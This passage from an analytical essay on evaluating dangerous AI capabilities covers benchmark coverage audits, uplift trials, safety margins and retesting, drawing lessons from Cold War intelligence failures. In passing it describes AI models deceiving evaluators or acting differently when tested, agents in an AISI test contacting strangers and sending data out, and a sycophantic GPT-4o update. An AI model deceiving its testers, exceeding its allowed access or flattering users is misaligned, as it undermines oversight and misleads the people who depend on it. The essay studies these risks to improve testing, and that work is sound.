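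Repeated runs, including the 3,000 failures, are also weaker evidence of what a model would do elsewhere if it behaves differently in a test. The model may deceive evaluators deliberately, as governments deceive inspectors, or it may recognise the test and change its behaviour without intending to deceive.

### Auditing what the tests cover

The easiest check is to list the channels that matter and count how many tests address each one. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this for 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. They took their list from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which names 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies for developers to consider. They used a language model to sort the questions, after comparing its judgments with those of experts on a sample of 597.

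| Item in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues studied mostly general benchmarks, such as exam and common-sense questions, and not the private tests that developers and their contractors run, so the zeros don't mean that nobody tests these things. They argue that private tests can't fill the gap in public evidence. Their counts show that a regulator who saw only these benchmarks would learn almost nothing about teams of agents.

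Counts can also exaggerate coverage. When the researchers grouped the items under broader risks, "harmful manipulation" appeared to have 88.2% coverage because they counted questions about hallucination and bias as relevant. Only 642 questions were about manipulation itself. Even those can't measure whether a model would get someone to sign a petition, because they are written questions with no one to persuade.

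Iraq before 1991 is the strongest example in favor of an audit. Inspectors saw little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site, and anyone who compared that figure with their clean report would have trusted the report less. The July 2026 test shows the main limit of an audit. AISI had given its agents internet access, so an auditor with a list of affordances would have marked internet access as covered. The list would have needed a separate entry for writing to strangers.

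### Starting from the harm

Evaluators can also start with a harmful outcome and work back to what would make it possible. The CSIS guide recommends specifying the outcome, who wants it, what that actor already has, and which remaining obstacle the model weakens. A state laboratory may need only a little help from AI before the harm becomes feasible, while a novice may still be far from that point after a great deal of help.

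The Iraq case again supports the method. An analyst who started from "Iraq has enriched uranium" and asked how it could get there would have had to consider electromagnetic separation, because American scientists had enriched uranium that way in the 1940s. Inspectors later used a stronger version of the same idea, environmental sampling, which looks for traces of the enriched uranium itself. AISI's security staff similarly noticed data leaving a system before they knew what the agent was doing.

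Looking for signs of an outcome takes less imagination than listing every route to it, but evaluators still have to name the outcome. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so working back from its existing list of harms would not have caught the GPT-4o problem. Some outcomes, such as a weapon design on a computer or a gradual change in users' beliefs, also leave few signs to detect.

The work takes a lot of expert time. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. Ten harmful outcomes would require 40 such comparisons, and testing different tools would add more.

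### Trials with people

Human uplift trials replace assumptions about usefulness with a measurement. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They define uplift as:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

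They argue that missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm, so a trial should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Their example is a fivefold increase. The laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 rules out an increase that large for its participants, models and tasks. It does not rule out a doubling, so a regulator worried about an increase of that size would have learned much less.

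Ruling out smaller effects takes more participants and more time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group. On the same schedule of 39 four-hour sessions, participants would spend a total of about 100,000 hours.

By then the models would be out of date. Two new ones appeared during the eight-week laboratory trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using earlier trials to work out the relationship. This would save time, but an unfamiliar channel could change that relationship. A model that watches a video feed and talks a beginner through each step might help far more than its score on a written exam would predict.

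The missile gap is a good argument for such trials. Analysts at the time inferred a large missile force from a successful test, much as the forecasters may have inferred success in the laboratory from high benchmark scores. Trials can also expose underestimates, as the experiments with real petitions did for persuasion. Null results still need careful interpretation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues say their null result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because they did not test more skilled users or models with specialised tools.

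### Outsiders who choose their own route

The people who design a test decide which routes are worth testing. Outsiders can try other routes if nobody restricts them to the same tasks. Project Naptime is the clearest success of this approach, because another team got far more out of a model than the benchmark's own testers had.

Outsiders don't necessarily notice what insiders miss. The CIA brought in outside metallurgists to judge the Alfa evidence, and most of them were wrong. Team B, also made up of outsiders, mostly added one view that was already familiar. The most useful outsiders in Iraq were people who had worked on the American calutrons in the 1940s, because they had direct experience of the method that others had dismissed.

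So an evaluator should look for people who know a different route, rather than people with no expertise. *Long range subjective probability* (2023) scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than generalists, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. For an AI hacking test, the right outsiders might include professional fraudsters or, failing that, fraud investigators.

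Outside testers need access to the model, enough time, and some assurance that the developer will act on what they find. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that testing before release has limited value if testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. Letting testers choose their own route is also dangerous when that route may lead to real people. After July 2026, an outside team should get that freedom only in an environment that can contain the results.

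### Safety margins

If a test shows only a lower bound, a developer can allow for the unseen part by acting before the measured capability reaches the danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a way to think about the size of the margin. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that tests detect them at some rate r per level. In the simplest case, where r is the same at every level, the chance that the tests fall short of the model's true level by more than m levels is:

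e^(−r × m)

Suppose r is 0.5. The tests will fall short by two levels on average, and there is a 5% chance that they fall short by more than six. A developer who accepts that 5% risk needs a margin of six levels. Tests that are twice as sensitive would cut the margin to three. If the tests have a blind spot and can detect nothing in the three levels just below the model's true level, the developer has to add those three levels to the margin.

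Nobody knows r for real tests, and it is hardest to estimate for channels that nobody has thought of. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale, since a model may be excellent at hacking and useless at laboratory work.

Evaluators can also use past errors to adjust new estimates, though this doesn't always help. The American estimate of the November submarine's top speed was 22 knots, and the boat could do almost 30. If analysts had known this and raised their 28-knot estimate for the Alfa in the same proportion, they would have reached about 38 knots, much closer to the actual 41. But a correction based on the missile gap, which followed years of overestimates, would have lowered the forecasts of the 1960s when they were already too low.

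The National Academies say that a missed innovation is more likely to harm national security than a failed one, which is an argument for erring towards overestimating a capability. But they were discussing which research the Army should fund, where a failure mostly wastes money. Exaggerating a threat can do other damage, as when belief in a missile gap led to the U-2 flight that the Soviets shot down. Caution at every step also compounds, as it did in the bomber and missile gaps, so it is safer to make a best estimate first and then add one margin that everyone can see.

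### Testing again after release

A model can become more capable in practice without itself changing, because people build better scaffolds and connect it to new tools. Project Naptime, for example, made the first hacking scores for GPT-4 Turbo obsolete. CSIS recommends that government agencies require repeat evaluations, incident reports, and a new assessment after any material change in performance.

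Evaluators can afford to repeat hacking tests. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, so evaluators would have to reserve them for large changes.

Iraq shows that repeated checks can correct errors in both directions. Inspections exposed the hidden programme after 1991, and the overestimate came only after they had stopped. American analysts in the 1960s also seem to have improved because they kept learning where their earlier judgments had been wrong. AI evaluators could get similar feedback by recording what they expect a model to do after release and later checking whether it did.

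But retesting doesn't undo a release. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back from people who have downloaded them. Discovering a capability after that can only help others prepare for it.

### How much evidence does an imagined channel need?

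A serious objection to searching for unfamiliar channels is that anyone can imagine another one and nobody can test them all, so an endless list of possibilities could justify any alarm. Strategic Air Command raised this kind of alarm when it suggested that Soviet missiles were hidden in monasteries, as did Team B when it suggested that the Soviets had a secret way of detecting submarines.

The first threshold comes from CSIS's definition, under which an impressive skill counts as dangerous only if it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. Anyone who proposes a new channel should therefore be able to say which obstacle it weakens and what else an actor would need to cause harm.

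The proposer should also say what evidence would count against the idea. Roland Inlow did this for the missile gap by estimating how many construction workers 500 missiles would need, while the monastery theory allowed for no such evidence.

Even a rough screening process can greatly shorten the list. Suppose evaluators imagine 1,000 channels, of which 10 are real. A quick test flags 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others, leaving about 58 channels, 8 of them real. A second, independent test of the same quality leaves about 6 real channels and 2 or 3 false ones. Screening the channels instead of investigating them all therefore misses about four real ones.

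How much evidence people require should depend on what they propose to do with it. A metallurgist who thought there was a 34% chance that the Soviets were building titanium hulls had no reason to announce that they were, but had more than enough reason to find out whether anyone could weld titanium in a hall full of argon. The same probability would be a poor reason to build hundreds of missiles.

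A threshold can also be too strict, as with OpenAI's rule of tracking only risks that evaluators can measure. A better rule would require a good measurement before costly action, but much less evidence before funding work to develop one.
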